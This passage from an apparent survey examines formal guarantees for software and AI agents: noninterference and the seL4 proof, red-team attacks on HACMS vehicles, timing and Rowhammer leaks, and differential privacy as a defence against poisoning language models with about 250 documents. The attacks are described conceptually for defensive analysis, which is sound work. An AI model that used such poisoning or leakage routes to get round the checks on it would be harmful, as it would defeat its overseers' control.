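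Henzinger and colleagues prove that the check takes polynomial time for machines that write one letter for each letter they read, and for others whose output leads or lags their input by at most a fixed amount. If that gap can grow without limit, the problem is undecidable even for machines without randomness or choice, meaning that no algorithm solves it for every such machine. For machines with choice, it is undecidable even for some that write one letter at a time. For systems whose timing also varies, *Lipschitz Robustness of Timed I/O Systems* shows that the check needs only polynomial memory under certain conditions.

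The method allows a different penalty for each pair of letters. A designer could set a penalty of 1,000 for "delete" in place of "read" and a penalty of 1 for a misspelt comment. If one wrong input letter with a penalty of 1 can turn a "read" into a "delete", the check fails for every K below 1,000.

### Remembering commands and forgetting disturbances

Ordinary software has to remember some inputs, such as the instruction to save a file, so a useful definition of robustness should allow this and still require the effects of noise to end. *Robustness of Sequential Circuits*, by Doyen, Henzinger and colleagues, divides a circuit's inputs into control inputs, which may have lasting effects, and disturbance inputs, whose effects must end. A circuit is robust if there is a number b such that, when two runs have the same control inputs, their outputs agree again within b steps of the last difference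 in their disturbance inputs.

Doyen and colleagues prove that a circuit is robust if and only if its output depends on at most a fixed number of recent disturbance inputs. The output may still depend on any number of past control inputs. This is the earlier result about machines whose output depends only on recent inputs, restricted to the inputs whose effects a designer wants to be temporary.

Doyen and colleagues measure the distance between two sequences by the last position at which they differ, because counting wrong outputs does not show how long after a wrong input they can occur. One of their circuits outputs 0 only at the first 0 in its input, and only if an odd number of 1s came before it. Otherwise it outputs 1. For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, its fourth output is 0. Changing the first input to 0 changes only the fourth output, which becomes 1. If 999,999 ones precede the first 0, the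 same change still causes only one wrong output, but at step 1,000,000.

The test for robustness takes polynomial time in the number of states. In a robust circuit with n states, the effect of a disturbance disappears within n(n − 1)/2 steps. A circuit with ten bits of memory has 1,024 states, so the limit is 523,776 steps.

Designers can sometimes make a fragile circuit robust by changing how commands are sent. Doyen and colleagues give the example of an arithmetic circuit that can add or subtract. A signal of 1 switches it from one operation to the other, and 0 leaves it as it is. If noise turns a single 0 into a 1, the circuit goes on performing the wrong operation until another switch. They suggest naming the required operation at every step instead, so that a wrong signal spoils only one calculation.

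A system that is robust against changed inputs may not be robust against missing or extra ones. Suppose a circuit copies its input at every second step and holds the value for two steps. For the input 0, 1, 0, 1, … it outputs only 0s. An additional 1 at the beginning shifts every later input by a step, and the circuit outputs only 1s. A lost or duplicated message can cause a similar lasting error in software that relies on counting messages.

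Robust parts can form a circuit that is not robust. A gate that outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1 has no memory, and a component that delays a signal by one step retains it only for that step. But if the gate's output feeds back into one of its inputs through the delay, a single 1 circulates forever, and the two parts together act as a latch. Connecting robust parts without loops always produces a robust circuit, but a circuit with loops has to be checked as a whole.

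Dividing the inputs also leaves the control inputs unprotected. Doyen and colleagues say designers must ensure those inputs are correct by other means, such as error codes or duplicate signals.

A designer may not be able to say which deviations are small, or how much weight each one should get. Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems*, avoid the need for either judgment by computing which deviations from expected conditions a system can tolerate without breaking a given safety rule. They model a deviation as a set of additional things the environment might do, and their method finds the largest such sets that are still safe.

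The researchers tested the method on a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose design flaw caused overdoses, several of them fatal. The machine must never fire an X-ray beam unless a component called the flattener is in place. Models of the Therac-25 and another machine, the Therac-20, both obey this rule as long as nurses type commands in the expected order. The Therac-25 model also obeys it when a nurse repeatedly presses "enter" or the up arrow after choosing a beam type. But it tolerates strictly fewer deviations than the Therac-20 model, and comparing the two sets of deviations exposed the fatal software bug. Once the researchers fixed the bug in their model, the two machines tolerated exactly the same deviations.

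## Proofs that need no distance: sound abstraction and isolation

Meira-Góes and colleagues compared the two radiation machines without deciding which deviations were small, because they checked only whether the safety rule still held. Two older kinds of proof, sound abstraction and isolation, also need no metric, so they can work in systems where one bit changes the whole outcome. Sound abstraction sorts a system's detailed states into a few groups and shows that the system never enters a harmful group. Isolation shows that one program has no effect on another.

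### How a coarse model constrains detailed states

Suppose a program saves files for an AI agent in a folder called `/work`, and nothing outside that folder may change. The program repeats four steps:

1. Read a file name from the agent.
2. Put `/work/` in front of the name to make a path.
3. Stop if the path contains `..`, which means "go up one folder".
4. Write the file at that path.

Without step 3, the name `../payroll.db` would lead out of the folder to a payroll database. It differs from the harmless name `.a/payroll.db` by one character, so a small Hamming distance from a safe name doesn't show that a name is safe. Testing every name is impossible, since a name of 255 bytes has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible values.

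The coarse model records only which step the program has reached and whether the path leads inside or outside the folder. After step 2, the model allows both kinds of path. At step 3, an outside path always stops the program, because a path that begins with `/work/` can leave the folder only through `..`. An inside path may stop the program or let it continue. The model therefore never reaches step 4 with an outside path, and a verifier can confirm this by checking a few states.

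To apply this result to the real program, we need a correspondence between real states and model states that meets three conditions:

- **Start.** Every possible starting state of the real system corresponds to a starting state of the model.
- **Step.** If a real state x corresponds to a model state z, and the real system can move from x to x′, then the model can move from z to a state that corresponds to x′.
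- **Harm.** If a real state is unsafe, every model state that corresponds to it is unsafe.

A correspondence that meets the first two conditions is a simulation relation. To see why safety carries over, suppose a real run reaches an unsafe state. The start condition guarantees that the model has a starting state corresponding to the first state of the run, and the step condition guarantees that the model can follow the run one move at a time. The harm condition then implies that the model also ends in an unsafe state. So if the model cannot reach an unsafe state, neither can the real system.

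This argument holds no matter how much changing one character alters the program's behavior. But it guarantees only what the model records. For example, the proof does not rule out the program overwriting the wrong file in `/work` because the agent got one letter of a name wrong.

The same method can carry over a guarantee of recovery. Rungger and Tabuada, whose definition of robustness gives a cost to each disturbance and each deviation, add two requirements to the simulation relation. The model must never count a disturbance as more serious than it really is, and it must never count a deviation as less serious. Then, at every moment,

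real deviation ≤ model's deviation ≤ limit from the model's disturbances ≤ limit from the real disturbances.

If the model recovers within four steps of a given disturbance, the real system does too. Rungger and Tabuada point out that some earlier methods used finite models that only approximate the real system, so their guarantees might not hold for it. An approximation can be wrong in either direction, and a safety case that relies on one needs a metric and a bound on the error.

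### False alarms and missing details

A model that allows every behaviour is sound for any system, but it is useless because it allows every harm. Useful models allow fewer behaviours, but still more than the system itself, and they sometimes reject a safe program.

Suppose a programmer improves step 3 so that the program works out where a path leads before deciding whether to stop. It now accepts `/work/drafts/../notes.txt`, which goes into a subfolder, comes back out and ends inside `/work`. If the model records only whether a path contains `..`, the verifier must treat this path as possibly leading outside `/work`, so it reports a violation that cannot happen. A more detailed model would remove this false alarm but have more states to check.

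Nora Ammann, who wrote ARIA's 2026 thesis, gives a biological example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, she proposes checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check avoids simulating a whole body, but she acknowledges it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

A detail missing from the model can do more damage than a false alarm. Many file systems allow symbolic links, which are files that redirect reads and writes to another location. If `/work/notes.txt` is a link to the payroll database, the program will pass its own check at step 3 and overwrite the database. The theorem about simulation relations is still true, but the step condition fails because the model has no move that matches this write. A verifier whose description of the file system omits links will not detect this failure.

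If the description includes links, the verifier rejects the program until the programmer adds a check for them, but someone has to think of including links first. A margin can't make up for a forgotten link, as it did for the sunlight and draughts left out of the water tank's model, because the write lands either inside the folder or outside it.

### Isolation as a comparison of two runs

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference by comparing two runs. Suppose an untrusted program A and a payroll program B share a computer. The first run executes a sequence of actions by both programs. The second starts from the same state and executes the same sequence with all of A's actions removed. A does not interfere with B if, for every such sequence, B observes the same thing in both runs.

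According to SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference*, the theory became a foundation for military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy. In such a system, A would be a program that handles secrets, and B a reader who must not learn them. The definition covers both uses because if nothing A does changes what B observes, A can neither disrupt B nor pass information to B.

Incremental stability also compares pairs of runs, and it allows a changed input to have an effect, provided that the effect stays in proportion to the change and dies out. Noninterference allows A's actions no effect on B, even for one step, but it doesn't limit how they affect A itself or how long either program retains information.

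Suppose A and B each own a one-bit latch. If A sets its latch in one run and not in the other, the two runs may differ forever, so the machine as a whole is not incrementally stable. But B's latch holds the same bit in both runs. A computer that keeps files for years can therefore isolate one program from another, even though the earlier proofs show that it cannot contract.

In feedback terms, the gain from A to B is zero. Any loop from A to B and back therefore also has zero gain, however strongly B affects A, so it meets the small-gain condition.

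### Unwinding conditions

The definition covers every sequence of actions, of any length. Noce (2026) explains that a system is simpler to verify with a condition on individual actions instead. Unwinding conditions are conditions of this kind.

Suppose A owns a number x and B owns a number y, and B can see only y. A can set x to 7 or double it. B can add 1 to y or double it. The table shows one sequence of actions, with and without A's actions.

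| Action | x, with A | y, with A | x, without A | y, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sets x to 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B adds 1 to y | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A doubles x | 14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B doubles y | 14 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The values of x move further and further apart, but the values of y always agree. To prove that this happens for every sequence, call two states equivalent for B if they have the same y. We then check three conditions:

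- B observes the same thing in any two equivalent states.
- Each of A's actions leads to a state that is equivalent to the one before it.
- If B takes the same action in two equivalent states, the resulting states are equivalent.

The two runs start in the same state. The second condition keeps them equivalent when A acts in one run and nothing happens in the other, and the third keeps them equivalent when B acts in both. The first condition then guarantees that B never observes a difference. This example has about a trillion sequences of 20 actions, but the proof only requires checking the four actions.

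Like a contraction proof, an unwinding proof works one step at a time, but it shows that equivalent states stay equivalent rather than that close states move closer. It uses only equality, so it needs no measure of how much two states differ.

The conditions can fail when two programs share a resource. Suppose the computer has room for x and y only while their sum is at most 20, so B's attempt to add 1 to y fails when the sum is already 20. When y is 5, B's action raises it to 6 if x is 0 but leaves it at 5 if x is 15. The two states were equivalent for B before the action and are not afterwards, which breaks the third condition. Calling states equivalent only if x agrees as well would not repair the proof, because A can change x, so the second condition would then fail.

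The program itself has to change. Giving A and B fixed limits of 10 each restores all three conditions, but then neither can use the other's spare room.

### The seL4 proof

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues carried out such a proof for the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is an operating system's core, reduced to a few functions such as sharing out memory and passing messages. They proved a form of noninterference for all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code, and a computer checked the proof. They assumed that every program running on the kernel is malicious, that these programs work together, and that the attacker knows the whole system's code.

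The designer of an seL4 system divides the programs and their memory into partitions and decides which partitions may send information to which. In one example, the second partition can read a page of the first partition's memory, and the first can send signals to the second. The theorem then guarantees that information flows only from the first to the second.

Under seL4's unwinding condition, a partition's contents after a single step may depend only on its own contents before the step, on the scheduler (the part of the kernel that decides which partition runs), and on the partition now running, if that partition has permission to send to it.

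The team applied this condition to a simpler specification instead of directly to the C code. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had shown that the specification allows everything the code can do, which makes the specification a sound abstraction of the code. Murray and colleagues proved noninterference for the specification and carried the result over to the code. They estimate that this reduced the effort about tenfold.

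Noninterference is harder to carry over from a specification to code than safety is. Suppose the specification lets the kernel give a program any free identification number. The program might then get any number regardless of what the other partitions have done, so the specification seems to leak nothing. But if the code always picks the lowest number that is free in the whole system, as the specification allows, a program that receives number 5 can infer that other programs hold 1 to 4.

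Murray and colleagues therefore had to remove every such open choice whose result a program could see. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. The noninterference proofs took about 26, and a new scheduler took the other two. The whole project lasted 21 months.

Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* reports that the original scheduler leaked information through its choice of what to run next, so a new one was needed. The new scheduler gives each partition fixed periods of time, whether it needs them or not, much like the fixed limits on x and y.

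The proof also exposed a leak that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object, such as a channel for messages, when a program gives up the last remaining permission to use it. One partition could therefore find out whether another still held a permission. The team closed this leak by requiring the designer to store a spare copy of every permission that crosses a partition boundary in a place no partition can reach, so that the last copy never disappears.

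Murray and colleagues assume that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct. Their proof also requires that devices do not write directly to memory and that the designer has set up the partitions properly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's machine code matches its C code, which reduces the need to trust the compiler. But Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, listed three remaining gaps: nobody had verified the kernel's start-up, the proofs treated the caches and memory-management hardware only abstractly, and they did not rule out timing leaks.

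### Attacks on the HACMS vehicles

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme that tested this approach against professional attackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the rules. The attackers, known as the red team, had the source code and all the design documents but no physical access to the vehicles. The programme assumed the hardware was correct.

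At the start, the red team had six weeks with the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the new version discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. After 16 months, the red team had another six weeks to attack the quadcopter and could not break in. The quadcopter did not yet run seL4, so isolation by seL4 cannot explain that result.

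Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, gave isolation a clearer test. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 the red team compromised the original version so thoroughly that they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then moved the mission computer's software onto seL4. One partition held all the security-critical code, and another ran the camera software on an ordinary Linux system, as Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale*.

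In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while the red team attacked it. The researchers had given the red team full control of the camera's partition to simulate a successful break-in. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

This is good evidence that the boundary held in a real machine against attackers who knew how it worked. It is weaker evidence that the proof was what stopped them, because the engineers had also changed the programming language, the message checks and the structure of the software. The attackers also had limited time, so their failure doesn't show that no attack would succeed. According to seL4's own website, hackers at the DEF CON convention in 2021 also failed to take over the quadcopter, but that trial had the same limitation.

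*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness, and that the argument connecting the kernel's properties to the safety of the whole vehicle was informal. The approach works only if the system's structure can enforce the safety property. If safety depends on the behaviour of many large components, isolating them from one another is not enough.

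The labour that verification takes is another limit. ARIA's call for cybersecurity projects in May 2026 estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA expects AI to reduce this labour. It cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models wrote programs with proofs for 82% of the specifications in one verification language, but only 27% in another. A small proof checker can confirm such a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

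### Leaks and faults below the model

The seL4 proof rules out leaks through the memory and registers in its model, but the model does not include exact timing. Murray and colleagues describe one leak that remains. The kernel cannot switch partitions in the middle of certain operations, so a program can delay the switch by requesting one just before its time runs out. Suppose A does this to send a 1 and refrains to send a 0. If B has a clock, it can read the bit by checking whether its turn starts late. At 100 turns a second, A could send a 256-bit encryption key in less than three seconds.

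Caches, which are small, fast memories, can leak in a similar way. If A's work pushes B's data out of a shared cache, B will take longer to read that data again. The kernel can clear the cache at every switch or reserve part of it for each partition, but both slow the computer down. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out timing leaks on modern commodity hardware, and that designers can only limit how much information gets through.

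Timing can also cause harm directly. If B has to respond within a deadline, a late start may make it miss the deadline, so a continuous change in delay can cause a discrete change in what B does next.

Other leaks involve hardware that the model omits. If someone adapts seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgets to clear them, one partition could use them to pass data to the next. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the proof might still succeed, because the kernel it describes never reads those registers.

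Some memory chips can break isolation through an effect known as Rowhammer, in which reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in a neighbouring row. If A's data sits next to B's, A may be able to change B's data while reading only its own. The second unwinding condition requires that A's actions leave B's memory alone, which is true in the model but not in such a chip. If the flipped bit belongs to the kernel's record of permissions, A may gain access to everything B owns, because the kernel will enforce the altered permission.

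### Dickson and Ammann on the machine beneath the proof

Andrew Dickson, who doubts that formal verification can guarantee safety against the most serious AI threats, regards such gaps as a basic limitation. In passages that Ammann quotes in her reply, he gives the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified its internal design, but their proof gave no protection against a short circuit or a defective transistor. He also asks how anyone can know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no manufacturing defects or secret back doors. Dickson accepts that proofs about software can be useful, but he objects to the step from the program to the physical machine.

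He also argues that guarantees about the world require detailed and complete data on its initial state. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model need not be exact. It can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and the bound can be correct even if nobody knows the full initial state. Ammann is right about this. The proof about the `/work` folder covers every file name, and the seL4 proof covers every program that might run on the kernel, so nobody has to measure or predict either.

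A sound model of faulty hardware is much harder to make useful. If the model allowed any bits to flip at any time, every state could follow every other, and a verifier could not prove anything safe. The model has to limit the number or location of the flips, and that limit must come from measurement, like the tank's 0.4 degrees. Engineers can measure how often cosmic rays flip bits, but an average rate does not limit an attacker who uses Rowhammer on chosen rows.

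Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup controller if they disagree. This works well when trouble builds up gradually. For example, an overheating tank can be detected before it becomes dangerous if its temperature is measured. But a flipped permission bit may have no visible effect until the forbidden write, which may itself be the harm. Switching controllers is then too late unless the data can be restored from a backup.

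Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to connect a proof to a particular machine, and acknowledges that this requires confidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Her claim that HACMS showed the feasibility of eliminating "all exploitable bugs" is too strong, because most of the vehicles' software had no proof and the attackers had no physical access to the hardware.

ARIA's call limits its main argument to attacks that send data over a network or other connection and exploit errors in code. This excludes misconfiguration, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that 30–40% of worldwide cyberattack costs come from attacks that do not rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. It expects AI to make the layers beneath verified code easier to attack, so it wants to extend proofs down to the compiled program and eventually the processor.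 Each extension would turn an assumption into something a verifier can check, but the lowest layer will always be a physical device that someone has to measure.

### Connecting isolated parts

Even on perfect hardware, two secure components can leak information when connected. Daryl McCullough showed this in the 1980s for a form of noninterference that allows components to make random choices. This form requires only that A's secrets not affect which observations are possible for B.

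A simplified version of his example shows the problem. During the day, a component receives secret messages and sends some of its own, tossing a coin to decide whether to send an odd or even number of them. In the evening, it publicly announces whether the total number sent and received is odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages it received, because the coin toss makes both answers equally likely.

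Suppose two such components each receive the secret messages that the other sends, and the first also receives n messages from outside. If the two exchange 7 messages and n is 3, the second component has a total of 7 and announces "odd", while the first has a total of 10 and announces "even". The announcements differ exactly when n is odd. Each coin toss hides the secret from anyone who hears only one announcement, but a listener who hears both can cancel out the random part.

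McCullough proposed a stronger condition, restrictiveness, that still holds after such connections. The seL4 theorem avoids the problem within one computer because it covers all the partitions on the kernel together, but it does not cover two connected computers.

Most useful programs also have to communicate, so designers rarely want complete isolation. They often want information to pass from A to B only through a trusted filter. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) proved an unwinding theorem for such policies and argued that an earlier theorem by Haigh and Young was incorrect. Later critics argued that the definition Rushby used accepts some systems that let forbidden information through. A proof checker cannot catch this kind of mistake because it confirms only that a system meets the chosen definition.

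Permission to communicate also does not limit what the messages can do. On the helicopter, the camera software had to send its results to the mission manager, the program that directed the flight. seL4 kept an attacker who controlled the camera from reaching the rest of the system except through this permitted link, but the attacker could still send false data over it, so the mission manager had to check everything it received. An AI agent that runs a payroll likewise needs permission to change the payroll database, so its designer cannot isolate the database from the agent and has to limit the changes the agent can make.

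## Limits on influence where isolation is impossible

A payroll agent has to change the payroll, so nobody can prove that the agent has no effect on it. A designer may still be able to prove that the effect stays below some limit, whatever the agent does.

### Gains and ceilings

A gain limits only the effect per unit of change. With the water tank's gain of 2, a steady heater error of 50 degrees can still shift the tank's temperature by 100. Putting a ceiling on the heater's output limits the total effect of any change. If the heater can add at most 4 degrees an hour, a tank that starts at the temperature of its surroundings never gets more than 8 degrees warmer than them, even if someone replaces the controller's software.

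A gain is of little use for an agent that writes commands, because edit distance does not show how much harm a wrong command does. A ceiling, such as a bank's refusal of every payment above £200, holds whatever text the agent writes, so we don't need a distance to tell us which mistakes are small.

A ceiling does not make a disturbance fade, as contraction does. The agent can reach the limit again with its next payment, so a useful ceiling has to cover a stated period or number of actions. It also has to be low. A company cannot lose more than everything it owns, but that ceiling reassures nobody. (Noninterference is a ceiling of zero.)

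### Counting the bits that pass

A limit on influence can be stated in bits. Noninterference is sometimes too strict, as Mestel explains in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019), so researchers in quantitative information flow calculate how much information one party can pass to another. If a program makes no random choices, the maximum number of bits it can pass in one run is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs the sender can cause. *NIFuzz* (2025) gives the example of a small program with four possible outputs, which can pass 2 bits.

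This research began with leaks of secrets, but the same measure applies to tampering. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider define contamination as the amount of information from untrusted inputs that reaches trusted outputs. An agent that picks one of eight actions from a menu can pass at most 3 bits per choice, while one that writes a 255-byte file name can pass up to 2,040 bits.

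The bit count requires no metric, but it does not limit harm. Suppose a payment program asks the agent whether to release £1 million. The answer "approve" carries one bit, while a one-megabyte comment in a log can carry eight million bits and do no damage. Clarkson and Schneider state that contamination measures only how much untrusted information is in the output, not what the user does with it.

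Average figures can mislead even about secrets. For the program with four outputs, the average is 0.5 bits, or about 0.0013 bits without accounting for the program's public input. Mestel cites Geoffrey Smith's example of a system that reveals a whole secret one time in eight. If the secret is a 256-bit key, the average leak is only 32 bits, even though a single attempt can give an attacker the entire key.

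Smith proposed measuring how much the output helps an attacker guess the secret. By this measure, k bits multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2ᵏ. Three bits of information about a four-digit PIN therefore raise the chance from 1 in 10,000 to at most 8 in 10,000. Later researchers proved that the attacker's expected payoff also grows by at most this factor, regardless of which guesses are rewarded or by how much. This limits the value of bits that the attacker uses as knowledge, but not of bits that a computer executes as commands, since an "approve" command releases the money without helping anyone guess a secret.

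Mestel also studied systems that two parties use repeatedly. He proved that in a finite-state system without random choices, the amount of information that can pass grows either linearly or logarithmically with time. A polynomial-time algorithm can determine which. He interprets logarithmic growth as safe and linear growth as dangerous.

Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any of a million steps, or never. An observer can see 1,000,001 different outcomes, or about 20 bits. An agent free to press the button or not at every step could pass a million bits. Mestel's division puts the single press on the safe side, which is reasonable when the concern is leaking secrets. But if the button deletes a database, the low bit count doesn't limit the harm, because one press is enough to delete it.

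### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, rather than how many bits the data can convey. Its original purpose was to keep published results from revealing much about any one person, but *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses it as a defence against people who tamper with training data.

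Let M be a training procedure that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

Suppose ε is 0.1, and training on honest data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that approves fraudulent payments. The factor e^0.1 is about 1.105, so an attacker who rewrites one record can raise the chance to at most about 0.11%. The limit is the same whether the attacker changes one letter of the record or all of it. If such a model would cost £1 million, the expected loss can rise by at most the same factor, from £1,000 to about £1,105.

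We can change k records one at a time. Each change multiplies the limit by e^ε, so k changes multiply it by e^(kε).

| Records changed | Factor at ε = 0.1 | Highest chance, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.72 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 70 | 1,097 | No limit below 100% |

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the chance of an outcome, but that limit grows exponentially with the number of records changed. Ma and colleagues also show that an attacker has to change at least ln(τ)/ε records to multiply the chance by τ. For a factor of 1,000 at ε = 0.1, that means 70 records.

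A weaker version of the definition adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. A result that is impossible on honest data stays impossible without δ, however many records the attacker changes, but with δ one changed record can give it a probability of up to δ. For k records, the added term becomes δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), according to *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021). At ε = 0.1, that is about 1,400δ for 50 records.

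*VaultGemma* (2025) describes how Google used this version to train a language model with one billion parameters. The guarantee has ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since e² is about 7.4, one sequence could raise the chance of an outcome from 0.1% to 0.74%. Three sequences could raise it to 40%, and for four the guarantee gives no useful limit. A long document can fill several sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

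*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so 250 records is a realistic size for an attack. At ε = 2, the factor for 250 records is about 10²¹⁷, which is too large to be a useful limit. Keeping the factor below 2 would require an ε below 0.003.

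Even so, 250 documents might not compromise VaultGemma. Ma and colleagues attacked simpler private learners and did less damage than the theory allows. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that general formulas for groups of records are usually loose, and an exact calculation for a particular method can give a tighter limit. But a safety case can rely only on a proven limit.

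The guarantee also makes the model less useful. *VaultGemma* reports that its private model scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for an ordinary Google model of the same size, and describes it as about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy limits the probability of a bad result but not its severity. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that the expected cost after an attack is at most the smaller of two numbers, one that grows with e^(kε) and the maximum possible cost. When k is large, the bound is the maximum possible cost, which a designer can reduce by restricting what the agent may do.

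### Permissions, quotas and spending caps

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and the operations its holder may perform on it. A program without a token for the payroll database cannot change that database, whatever commands it writes. *L3M* (2026) describes software that runs AI agents and uses tokens to limit what certain actions can affect. For example, an agent may change files only inside its own folders.

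A quota limits how many times an agent can act. With a quota of ten deletions an hour, the faulty task in Cloudflare's February outage would have deleted ten address blocks instead of about 1,100 before an engineer stopped it.

Spending caps are easy to prove. Suppose an agent buys office supplies from an account that holds £100, and only a person can add more. Before each payment, the account program checks that the amount is above zero and no greater than the balance, then subtracts it. The balance never falls below zero, so the payments can't total more than £100 unless a person adds money.

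The proof covers a few lines of code in the account program and none of the agent's billions of weights. It holds even if a rounding error changes the agent's next word, an attacker writes the agent's instructions, or someone installs a different model. But the account program must check that each amount is above zero, or a payment of −£500 would add money to the balance. It must also check the balance and subtract the payment in one uninterrupted step, or two payments of £100 could both pass the check before either reduces the balance. Amazon's outage in October 2025 began with a similar gap between a check and a write.

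Caps on individual agents add up, so a thousand agents with £100 accounts can lose £100,000 between them. If a program refills every account each morning, they can lose £36.5 million a year. If agents can create new agents, each with its own £100, the total loss has no limit unless the money comes out of the creator's account.

The chance of losing the full amount depends on whether the agents fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of spending its £100 on a fraud. The expected loss is £1,000 whether or not their failures are linked. If the agents fail independently, the chance of losing £3,000 or more is less than one in a million. If they are copies of one model and all receive the same fraudulent invoice, they may all pay it, so there could be a 1% chance of losing the whole £100,000.

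Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Part of this comes from the questions themselves. Two forecasters who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on what the analyst counts as independent. These points help explain the correlation, but a thousand simultaneous losses cost the owner of the accounts the same whatever their cause. Until there is evidence that agents fail separately, it is safer to plan for the full £100,000.

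### What an undo can restore

Designers can also reduce the harm by making actions reversible. A database can treat an agent's changes as provisional and discard them if a check fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that extend this idea to longer tasks. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a payment, and runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. STRATUS works in limited transactions and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or revert each one.

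An action can be undone only if someone has the power to undo it. *GoEX* (2024) observes that this is possible in a file system or database with full administrator access, but may not be in an email service such as Gmail. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) cites voided bank transactions as a precedent for undoing agents' actions. It also warns that nobody can undo a physical injury caused by a robot, and that people may monitor their agents less carefully if they expect mistakes to be reversible.

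Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or whoever it acts for, can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The third condition rules out disclosures. If an agent emails the payroll to a stranger, deleting the sent message restores the mailbox, but the stranger still knows everyone's salary.

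Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant. He agreed with 75, rated 67 tools as harder to reverse and rated six as easier. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the review suggests that the draft labels overstate how reversible the tools are.

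The experiments also show that undoing an action can do harm. An agent edited a file, another writer later changed a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the later change. Merging the two versions kept both changes, but when changes overlapped, the decision had to be left to someone else. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created made everything look as it did before, but also deleted a row that someone had since added.

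A rollback also limits harm only if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent corrupts ten records an hour and nobody checks for a week, someone will have to repair 1,680 records and revisit any decisions based on them.

### When one altered component alters others

So far each ceiling has covered one agent or account, but a component that goes wrong can affect others. Suppose each altered component alters on average R others. One alteration then leads to R more in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first component, is at most

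1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The heater's error added up in the same way, with R equal to ½. But here we only count components as altered or unaltered, so we need no distance between their states. If each component can do at most £100 of damage, the limits are:

| R | Expected number altered, at most | Expected damage, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | £200 |
| 0.8 | 5 | £500 |
| 0.95 | 20 | £2,000 |

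When R is close to 1, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the limit. If R is estimated at 0.95 but is actually 0.99, the limit is 100 components instead of 20.

At R = 1, each round can add another component on average, and only the size of the network limits the total. The expected total can still be much smaller than the network. Under the random model of spread in *Spectral Bounds in Random Graphs Applied to Spreading Phenomena and Percolation* (2016), one altered component in a network of a million leads to an expected total of at most about 25,000 when R = 1.

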